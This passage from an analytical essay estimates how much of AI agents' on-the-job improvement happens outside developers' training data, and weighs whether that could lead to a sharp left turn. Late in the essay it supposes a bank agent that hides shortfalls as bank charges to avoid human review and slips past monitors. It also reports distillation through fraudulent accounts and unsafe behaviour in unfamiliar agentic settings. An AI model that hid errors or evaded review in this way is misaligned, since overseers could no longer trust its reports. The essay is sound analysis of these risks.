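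Public chats were much less useful for predicting misbehaviour by agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked separately at six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The prediction errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and they contained little of the tool use that leads to such failures. A developer that relied on consumer chats to anticipate how business agents behave could make a similar mistake.

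Even a representative sample can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

### Distillation by other developers

Use of one company's model can also improve another company's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based the accusation on account data, internet addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence.

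According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which would provide scores for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Moonshot and MiniMax focused on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The developer copying Claude gets complete transcripts this way. But it wrote the requests to draw out abilities Claude already had, so the transcripts would not contain what an agent had learned at a bank. A published model could pass on more of that knowledge. If the bank fine-tuned an open-weight model on its payment records and released it, any developer could run the model and, where the licence allowed, train on its answers. This would reveal some of what the model had learned from the records without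 releasing the records themselves.

### What each channel carries

The entries in this table are judgements based on how each channel works, since developers do not publish how much they learn from each.

| Channel | Task types | Full transcripts | Outcomes | Rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in sharing | Those of customers who join | Yes | Sometimes, through shared evaluations | By chance |
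| Feedback and bug reports | Those that users report on | Yes, when the report includes the session | The user's opinion | Yes, if a user notices and reports them |
| Staff use | Mostly software and research | Yes | Yes | Some, in the staff's own kinds of work |
| Bought data and contractors' work | Those the developer pays for | Possibly | Often, if the records include results | Some, if the seller kept them |
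| Simulated workplaces | Those that engineers think of | Yes, but of simulated work | An automatic grade | Only those that engineers can anticipate or that arise in the simulation |
| Public code, Skills and agent-written text | Those that people publish | Seldom | Sometimes, in a project's history | Some, in public bug reports |
| Aggregate analysis | Yes, for the traffic it covers | No | Only what Claude can infer from the conversation | No, because it drops small clusters |
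| Tests on recorded conversations | Those in the recordings | Only those the developer already holds | No, only the model's behaviour | Only if the sample is large enough |
| Distillation | Those the copying developer chooses | Yes, but they go to the copying developer | Only if that developer checks the answers | Seldom |

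## How much of the gain happens out of the developer's sight

Neither developers' published terms and accounts nor the experiments on agents' memory show how much of the deployment-time gain happens in use that never reaches training. Any estimate therefore has to combine rough figures for usage by each route with guesses about how much the models improve there. With plausible inputs, the estimated share ranges from about half to more than nine-tenths.

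### Anthropic's revenue by route

The most detailed evidence about routes comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, filed on 26 October. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) had already reported some of the figures from a confidential copy. In 2025, about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue of nearly $4.6 billion came from customers who pay by how much they use Claude. Subscriptions brought in $789 million, or about 17 per cent. In the first half of 2026, usage-based payments made up around 80 per cent of the $16.3 billion in revenue, according to The Indian Express (2026).

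CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that most usage-based revenue comes from businesses. Anthropic does not train on business customers' sessions by default, so roughly four-fifths of its revenue probably comes from use that it cannot train on without the customer's permission.

Anthropic can train on only part of the use that brings in the other fifth of its revenue. Subscribers to the Pro and Max plans can refuse training, and the subscription figure may also include accounts that companies buy for their staff. If Anthropic can train on 70 per cent of what subscribers do and 2 per cent of usage-based work, only about 16 per cent of its revenue comes from use it can train on. Both of those percentages are guesses.

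The cloud companies Amazon and Google brought in 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) gives 48 per cent for the first half of 2026, including Microsoft, compared with 11 per cent in 2023. These percentages overlap with the usage-based share and should not be added to it, because a bank that pays by the token through Bedrock counts towards both.

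Anthropic itself handles the data for Claude Platform on AWS, so cloud companies did not necessarily hold the text for 48 per cent of Anthropic's business. The percentage also depends on Anthropic counting a cloud customer's whole payment as revenue, although the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. Subtracting those fees lowers the cloud share for that year from 47 to about 43 per cent.

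The customers who spend the most are probably the least willing to share their sessions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that those spending at least $100,000 a year supplied 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The blogger thezvi lists Fable's data retention problems among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, along with complaints about several Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, some customers used Claude less because Anthropic wanted to store their text for 30 days, and they would have been even less willing to let it train on that text.

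A few customers' decisions about training could still change the trainable share considerably. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If one of them paid entirely by use and had agreed to training, about a seventh of Anthropic's usage-based revenue would have come from trainable use. Anthropic has since become less dependent on its biggest customers, with the top five supplying about 36 per cent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 21 per cent in the third.

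A single company may also use more than one route. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), in the third quarter more than half of the customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both Claude Platform, which serves customers' own software, and at least one of Anthropic's applications, up from about 30 per cent in late 2025.

### OpenAI's larger consumer business

OpenAI earns a much smaller share of its revenue from API customers. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (2025), a Turkish article, gives a projection of $1.8 billion in API revenue for 2025, about 14 per cent of OpenAI's planned revenue of $13 billion.

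If all the rest came from consumers, and the guesses of 70 and 2 per cent applied to OpenAI too, about 39 per cent of its revenue would come from use that it can't train on. The true share should be higher because companies also buy ChatGPT accounts for their staff, and OpenAI doesn't train on those by default. Even so, the gap from Anthropic's 84 per cent is large enough that one developer's figures can't represent the industry. These reports give no similar breakdown for Google.

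The two companies also count revenue differently. OpenAI has told investors that the way Anthropic counts cloud sales inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, while Anthropic says it follows established accounting practice.

### Why revenue, tokens, users and tasks give different answers

Revenue leaves out people who use a chatbot for free. ChatGPT had about 800 million active users in October 2025, and only 5 per cent of them paid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic targets gigantic $26 billion in revenue by the end of 2026* (2025). OpenAI could train on the conversations of the other 760 million unless they had opted out. The share of use that OpenAI could train on would therefore look larger measured by users than by revenue.

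Prices distort the comparison as well. At the prices Tom's Hardware listed, $1,000 bought about 67 million tokens of input to Claude Opus 4, or 800 million tokens of input to GPT-5. Price differences also help explain why open-weight models have a much larger share of the tokens on OpenRouter than of the spending there. Subscription fees are an even poorer measure of volume, because someone who runs a coding agent all day can pay the same monthly fee as someone who asks one question a week.

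An invented example shows how far the measures can differ. A developer has 900 consumers, who each request ten tasks a month, and 100 business users, whose agents each do 60. A consumer's task takes about 3,300 tokens and an agent's takes 45,000. Forty-five of the consumers pay $20 a month, and the businesses pay $10 per million tokens.

| Measure | Consumers | Businesses | Business share |
|---|---|---|---|
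| Users | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Tasks | 9,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| Revenue | $900 | $2,700 | 75% |
| Tokens | 30 million | 270 million | 90% |

Tasks are the most natural unit for measuring deployment-time gains, since most experiments count the tasks an agent completes. But counting tasks gives a trivia question the same weight as a week of payment matching. Token counts reflect the size of a job better, though they can fall as an agent improves. A developer that measures use in tokens might record less use after an agent learns to find the right file immediately.

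### Estimating the share of the gain

The share of use outside training would equal the share of the gain only if models improved equally on every route. To allow for differences, the estimate weights each route's use by the average gain there:

S = Σ u(1 − t)g ÷ Σ ug

S is the share of all deployment-time gain that happens in use whose transcripts the developer cannot train on. For each route, u is its share of all use, t is the trainable fraction of that use, and g is the average gain, for example in percentage points of tasks completed. Σ means the sum over all routes. If u is a share of tasks, g must be the gain per task.

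The values in the next table are invented. The table divides AI use into consumer chat, business use of closed models, and use of open-weight models that people run without the developer's involvement.

| Route | Share of use (u) | Trainable fraction (t) | Average gain (g) | Total gain (ug) | Gain outside training, u(1 − t)g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
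| Business use | 0.4 | 0.02 | 10 | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Independently run open weights | 0.2 | 0 | 8 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | | 6.40 | 5.76 |

With these values, 71 per cent of use is outside training. S is 5.76 divided by 6.40, or 90 per cent, because most of the improvement happens in business use. If the average gain in consumer chat were 10 points instead of 2, the total gain would rise to 9.60 and the part outside training to 6.72. S would fall to 70 per cent with no change in use or privacy settings.

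In this example, nearly all the gain that reaches training comes from consumers. S therefore depends mainly on their share of the total gain, which is an eighth in the first version and about five-twelfths in the second. Even if consumers had all the gain, S would still be 30 per cent, because they withhold 30 per cent of their use.

Changing the inputs gives the following results. Wherever a row changes the shares of use, they still add up to 1.

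| Change to the first version | S |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Consumer gain of 10 | 70% |
| Business gain of 2 | 82% |
| Trainable fraction of consumer chat 0.4 | 94% |
| Trainable fraction of consumer chat 0.9 | 88% |
| Trainable fraction of business use 0.1 | 85% |
| No open weights, with use split equally between consumers and businesses | 87% |
| Consumer share of use 0.1, business share 0.7 | 97% |
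| Consumer share of use 0.7, business share 0.1 | 75% |
| Consumer share of use 0.7, business share 0.1, and consumer gain of 10 | 49% |

The formula assumes that, within a route, people who allow training get the same average gain as people who refuse. That may be wrong if those who refuse include many programmers with long-running agents. If the withheld 30 per cent of consumer chat has an average gain of 4 points, while the average for all consumer chat stays at 2, S rises from 90 to 94 per cent.

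Memory can make an agent worse, and a route where agents mostly pick up bad habits would have a negative g. If consumers lost 2 points on average instead of gaining 2, S would be 110 per cent, which makes no sense as a share. A developer with such a route would have to total gains and losses separately.

### Which inputs rest on evidence

The best-supported inputs are the trainable fractions for business use and for open weights. Standard business contracts justify a value near zero for business use, though the figure of 0.02 is a guess. For open-weight models that other people run, the fraction is zero unless somebody sends transcripts back to the developer.

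There is less support for the 0.7 in consumer chat, because the large chatbot companies don't publish opt-out rates.

The estimates of each type of use's share are even less reliable. Judging by revenue, business use appears to be larger than consumer use at Anthropic but smaller at OpenAI, and neither company's figures cover models that people run themselves. OpenRouter and Vercel count tokens, but both mainly serve programmers.

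An average gain of 10 points for business use is within the range of the experiments, though somewhat above the 7 or 8 points that memory added for GitHub's Copilot agent and in ReasoningBank. And many businesses use a model without lasting memory. The figure of 8 points for open weights is based on the assumption that users give those models similar notes and scaffolds.

The consumer gain is the hardest estimate to defend, because the experiments tested agents on websites, code and office tasks rather than ordinary chat. The gain is probably low for short, unrelated conversations. But a freelance programmer on a consumer plan can keep the same kind of notes file for an agent as a company does. If a quarter of consumer use came from such agents, with a gain of 10 points, and the rest stayed at 2, the consumer average would rise to 4 and S would fall to 83 per cent.

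The most useful measurement would therefore compare the gain in consumer use with the gain in business use. For consumers who have allowed training, a developer could have its software ignore saved notes on a random selection of tasks and compare the results with similar tasks where the model had its notes. Some business customers could run the same comparison and report only the two success rates, without sharing transcripts. Both comparisons would need the same standard of success, because a chatbot user's satisfaction is a different kind of evidence from a correctly matched payment.

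Developers already have some of the other figures. Anthropic charges most business customers by the token, so it needs a count of their tokens even when it keeps none of their text. It could publish totals for consumer plans, direct business customers and cloud platforms without revealing what anyone wrote. An opt-out rate would also be easy to publish, but it matters less in this example, because raising the trainable fraction of consumer chat from 0.4 to 0.9 changes S by only about six points.

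### Gains that the developer already knows about

S counts improvements that happen where direct training data is unavailable, including those the developer designed. For example, if a bank uses OpenAI's context management under a contract that forbids training, the benefit counts towards S, although OpenAI can measure the feature's effect in its own tests. The developer could therefore know something about most of the gain even if S were high.

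Suppose the developer can reproduce 60 per cent of the gain on every route by testing its own features, memory systems and example notes. If S is 90 per cent, the gain that is both outside training and impossible for the developer to reproduce is

0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36

or 36 per cent of the total. The 60 per cent is invented too, and the real figure probably varies by route. OpenAI can easily test software that it supplies to every customer, but it cannot reproduce what a bank's agent has learned about the bank's own clients.

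Developers also learn about some use that they are not allowed to train on. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who later turned out to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Anthropic can restrict or block these customers even if it is not allowed to train on their sessions. But developers rarely learn from investigating violations that an agent has become better at permitted work.

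## Whether training on visible use can shape unseen use

A developer might not need transcripts from banks and hospitals to influence how its model behaves there. A pollster can estimate how a country will vote by interviewing a few thousand people, and a developer could perhaps learn enough from the sessions it may train on. This optimistic reply has three premises:

1. The same weights run everywhere, so training that changes the model for one customer changes it for all of them.
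2. The use that a developer can see and train on resembles the use that it can't.
3. Behaviour that the model learns from visible use carries over to unseen use.

If all three are true, the developer needs a good sample of use rather than every transcript. It would then matter much less that half or more of the deployment-time gain may happen outside training.

### The same weights in different surroundings

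Closed models usually run on the same weights whether or not the developer can see the use. A bank that buys Claude through Bedrock normally runs the same model as a freelance programmer on a consumer plan. If Anthropic trains the next Claude to report when a repair has failed, the bank's agent will run on the retrained weights too, even though Anthropic never saw the bank's sessions.

Users of open-weight models can keep an old version or retrain it, but retraining doesn't necessarily erase what the developer taught. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents to be safe and then trained them to be more helpful. On 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, 84 per cent of the safety gain survived the second round of training, more than the researchers had expected. This is reassuring about users who only want a more useful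 model, but users who want to remove a model's refusals can train it specifically to do so.

The same model weights can also behave very differently in different settings. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares responses to the same prompts with and without tools. In text-only chat, the researchers recorded no violations, so a developer that had only those transcripts would have found nothing wrong. With tools, violation rates were as high as 85 per cent. The prompts were ones a model ought to refuse, so the figure doesn't indicate how often violations occur in ordinary office work.

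Real ChatGPT traffic shows a similar pattern, though less dramatically. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and its successor. Changes in what people asked for may explain part of this. OpenAI also changed the standing instructions during those months, which can change behaviour without changing the weights.

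### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

A sample can be very good at finding rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of visible sessions, a random sample of n sessions contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in one in a million visible sessions, a sample of ten million has about a 99.995 per cent chance (1 − e⁻¹⁰) of including it at least once. A sample of three million has about a 95 per cent chance. If the behaviour occurs only in unseen settings, however, no sample of visible sessions will include it, however large.

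Many cases would fall between these two. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in one of every 1,000 sessions spent matching payments in a bank's ledger, and one in 10,000 visible sessions involves that kind of work. The mistake then occurs once in ten million visible sessions. A developer with ten million transcripts would expect one example, with a 37 per cent chance of having none. If a bank ran 2,000 such sessions a day, the agent would make the mistake there about twice a day.

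Developers may also fail to notice examples they already have. In ten million transcripts, a one-in-a-million behaviour appears about ten times. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one ordinary session in 10,000, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside those ten. Williams and colleagues set a more modest target in their search for new kinds of misbehaviour, aiming to detect anything that occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 conversations.

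### Who is missing from the sample

Customers use contracts and privacy settings to withhold sessions because of the work they do, so the developer loses particular kinds of use as well as volume. Banks and hospitals have legal duties that most consumers don't. They connect agents to internal systems that nobody outside has used, and they give those agents custom instructions, tools and stores of notes. Unseen use therefore involves a larger share of regulated firms, private tools and customised agents than visible use does. An agent with months of notes also has more room to improve on the job than a chatbot that starts afresh each time.

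A developer could give more weight to visible use that resembles the use it cannot see, such as the work of freelance bookkeepers who match payments on a consumer plan. Pollsters do something similar when they reach too few young people. Williams and colleagues suggest a related method for rare failures, in which a developer oversamples conversations likely to cause trouble and then corrects for the bias. But these methods need some examples to start from. If no consumer has ever connected an agent to a hospital's records system, the developer has no examples of that use to give more weight to.

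Visible use probably resembles unseen use closely for common work. A company's programmers and a hobbyist both ask AI to fix failing tests, and training on the hobbyist's sessions may give a model most of what it would have learned from the company's. The resemblance is probably weaker for agents' work, which depends more on each customer's own tools and records. Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts from public chats against ChatGPT conversations only, and they say that forecasts for agents would need a separate check. They also warn that their good results with recent traffic don't show that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as access to a new kind of tool.

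### Skills in unfamiliar settings

Even a perfect sample of visible use would help only if what the model learned from it carried over to unseen use. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied this by using reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models in one of five simulated environments, then testing them in all five. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in points on each environment's score.

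| Training environment | What the agent does there | Gain in that environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buys products on a simulated website | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | Answers questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | Makes items in a text game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | Does household tasks described in text | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | Moves around a simple grid | +21.8 | −3.2 |

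The model gained an average of 41.5 points where it had trained and 3.4 points elsewhere, about a twelfth as much. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters gained 3.3 points elsewhere.

How much the training carried over depended on what the environments had in common. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, because both require the agent to write good searches and pick out the relevant results. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and the model seems to have come to depend on that list. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning in one domain greatly improves an agent there but often makes it worse in others.

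These experiments probably understate what a leading developer can achieve, since it trains much larger models on far more varied work. Realistic training also seems to help. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes training a model in a simulated customer-support operation and then testing it on Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks involving 32 applications and 604 tools. The tasks included grading coursework and keeping product stocks consistent across databases, which have little to do with customer support. The model's success rate on the set rose from 18.8 to 25.6 per cent. It still failed about three-quarters of the tasks, but some of what it learned was useful outside its training environment.

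A model's skill at choosing the right tool may transfer to new settings more easily than its skill at using the tool well. According to *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026), a model trained to select tools can choose from new collections in new fields without further training. *Toolcompass* (2026) describes a way to get a similar effect by teaching a model to treat tools with the same function alike. However, its survey of other research notes weak transfer between agents' environments.

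When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, so a developer may need to train on only some of the tasks in a familiar setting. They also found that a model could train in one environment after another without losing much of what it had learned before. If agents do badly with hospital records, a developer can build a simulated records system and add it to the training, but only once it knows about the problem.

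### Safe behaviour in unfamiliar settings

The argument about a sharp left turn depends more on whether good conduct carries over to unseen use than on whether skill does. If an agent learns new things while working at a bank, the developer wants it to stay within its permissions and report honestly when it uses what it has learned.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares models trained to imitate teachers that carried out tasks safely with models trained to imitate teachers that ignored safety. The models imitated both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but imitated the safe teachers considerably less well on new tasks. The paper's explanation is that the safe way to do a task depends on the task in complicated ways. For example, deleting duplicate files is sensible on a programmer's laptop but may be illegal in a hospital archive.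 If this explanation is right, a developer could train on many more visible sessions and the model could still act unsafely on unfamiliar tasks, because extra examples of familiar tasks don't teach it what is safe in a new one.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites some direct evidence of such a gap between chat and agentic work. In one experiment, ordinary training on human ratings made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. The paper points out that developers implicitly assume good behaviour will persist when somebody puts the model in a new scaffold, and says that nobody yet knows how large the difference usually is with current training methods.

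A developer can narrow the gap by training on agent sessions as well as chats, and consumer plans for Claude Code and Codex supply many such sessions. The bank's agent would still run in a different scaffold with different tools. Pope expects a model trained to act in a certain way to act similarly in similar circumstances. The experiments fit that expectation, but they don't show whether working on a bank's ledger is similar enough to working on a hobbyist's code.

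### Influence without control

Training on visible use clearly has some influence on unseen use. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that some influence may not be enough. Pope's conditions for a repeat of the human leap included an inner learner billions of times stronger than the outer process and no outside intervention. Mowshowitz replies that trouble requires only that the inner learner be better at the relevant things and that the outer process fall short of effective control.

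His example is natural selection, which has never stopped acting on human culture. A celibate religious order is limited in size because it cannot grow by having children. Selection kept culture better aligned with reproduction when culture changed slowly than it does now that culture changes fast. A developer could be in a similar position if it trained a new model every few months while agents in private use picked up new habits every day.

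Pope replied that Mowshowitz had misread the list, which gave the conditions for a sharp left turn with the same cause as the human one. Pope had not claimed that they covered every way an AI could become misaligned. Mowshowitz later accepted that he had read one of Pope's claims more strongly than Pope intended, but he still expected that large enough advances in capability would break every known alignment technique. By Pope's account, showing that a bank's agent doesn't meet his conditions rules out only a sharp left turn with that cause, and other routes to disaster have to be judged separately.

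### Whether private lessons can add up

Human culture became powerful because people could build on what others had learned, but agents in separate companies mostly can't learn from each other this way. If the bank's agent discovers a faster way to sort out split payments, its note on the method stays in the bank's files, and an agent at another bank has to discover the method again.

Suppose 100 banks each have an agent that learns ten useful lessons a month, two of which would help at any bank. After a year, each agent has 120 lessons, 24 of them general. If the banks pooled the general lessons and no two were the same, each agent would gain 2,376 from the other banks. If every agent had learned the same 24 general lessons, pooling would add nothing.

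Agents that run on the same weights are quite likely to learn overlapping lessons. This helps the developer, because a lesson that the same model finds independently at dozens of banks may well also turn up in visible use or in the developer's own tests. Lessons that depend on private tools or records are the most likely to stay hidden, but they are also the least useful elsewhere.

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that animals had many ways to pass on what they learned long before humans did, including teaching and imitation. Pope replied that those channels had filled up, so they gave each generation a fixed head start, whereas human culture kept growing. A notes file with a size limit, or a memory that expires after 28 days like GitHub's, may behave more like the animals' channels, with the agent improving for some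 months and then leveling off.

Agents also need to identify which lessons to keep. Pope argued that a system can improve itself only while it can tell its better outputs from its worse ones, and that its measure of quality usually stops tracking real quality sooner or later. Chess is an exception because its rules determine who won, but no such rules determine which of two scientific theories or business strategies is better. By this reasoning, private agents should improve for longest in work like payment matching, where customers eventually complain about mistakes, and should stall or pick up bad habits where they have to grade their own work.

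Kulveit does not accept that the amount of transmitted learning was what mattered. He imagines a world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits lets a human ancestor cast a spell that greatly improves its chances of survival. A species there could have plenty of capacity to pass on learning and still not benefit until somebody found the string. He suggests that language or culture may have been more like a piece of code than a larger quantity of data. For AI, the equivalent might be a short set of instructions that lets agents organise their work far better, and counting transcripts would reveal little about whether anyone had found it. Kulveit doesn't predict this, but he argues that people understand the human case too poorly to rule out a sudden change by analogy, as Pope does.

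### What could spread widely and stay out of view

A short set of instructions could spread very fast as a Skill, a public scaffold or a fine-tuned open-weight model. Anyone can copy these, so they resemble human culture much more than private notes do. Developers can copy them too. If a public Skill suddenly made agents much better at something, a developer could run its model with and without the Skill and train the next model on the results. Noticing which Skill to test might be harder, since about two million are in circulation.

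To spread widely and remain hidden, lessons would need a large private network, which one company could provide. Suppose a software firm sells a payment agent to 300 banks, runs it on an open-weight model on its own servers, and collects general lessons from all the banks in one central library. Each bank's agent improves from the experience of the other 299. The firm can see which lessons led to correctly matched payments and could fine-tune the model on them, while the model's original developer receives none of this data.

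If the firm used a closed model under zero data retention, the developer's safety software could check the lessons for misuse, but the developer could not train on them. A very large company could build the same kind of library for its own departments, and criminal groups could similarly share attack tools in private.

The payment firm comes closest to the human pattern, because its library of lessons grows, many agents draw on it, and what stays in it depends on practical results. One important difference is that the firm's engineers own the library and can read it, test it or delete entries, whereas nobody could edit early human culture. But the engineers might not recognise a dangerous lesson, particularly if agents wrote thousands of entries a week. A commenter on Kulveit's post suggests that the real danger will come when AI systems find more efficient ways than human language to pass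 knowledge to one another. Engineers might then be unable to read the library at all, though the notes and Skills in current experiments are mostly ordinary text and code.

### Missed gains and dangerous gains

The evidence that training misses some gains is strong. Contracts keep most business sessions out of training, and skills and safe habits carry over only partly to unfamiliar settings. This evidence does not show that the missed gains are sudden, general or misaligned, or that something dangerous is happening in the sessions that developers miss.

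Known cases have some of these properties without the others. The expert Skill for detecting network intrusions produced a sudden gain, but it was narrow and anybody could inspect it. OpenAI's context management probably helps with many kinds of long task, but OpenAI designed and measured it. Pope would expect general gains to be rare in private use, because he thinks an AI can extend its competence to a new field only by gathering data from that field. On that view, a bank's records should make an agent better at banking but not in other fields.

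Misaligned gains seem easier to imagine on a small scale. Suppose the bank's agent discovers that it can close a case without human review by recording a small shortfall as a bank charge. It saves this in its notes and from then on closes nearly every case. The agent has improved by the bank's measure, but its notes now contain instructions to hide errors. The developer's monitor probably wouldn't flag the entries, because they look like routine bookkeeping, and no transcript would reach a training run. But the habit developed gradually and works only in that bank's system, and an auditor could find it by reading the notes or checking the charges.

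A sharp left turn in unseen use would need a sudden and general gain that also broke the agent's alignment. Pope asks why anyone should single out that combination once the analogy with evolution is rejected, while Mowshowitz thinks large advances in capability will produce it by default. Knowing the share of gains that training misses cannot settle this disagreement, because it doesn't show how common dangerous gains are. If the share doubled from 45 to 90 per cent and the missed gains were otherwise of the same kind, developers would miss twice as many dangerous ones, but that could be a rise from one in ten to two in ten or from one in a billion to two in a billion.
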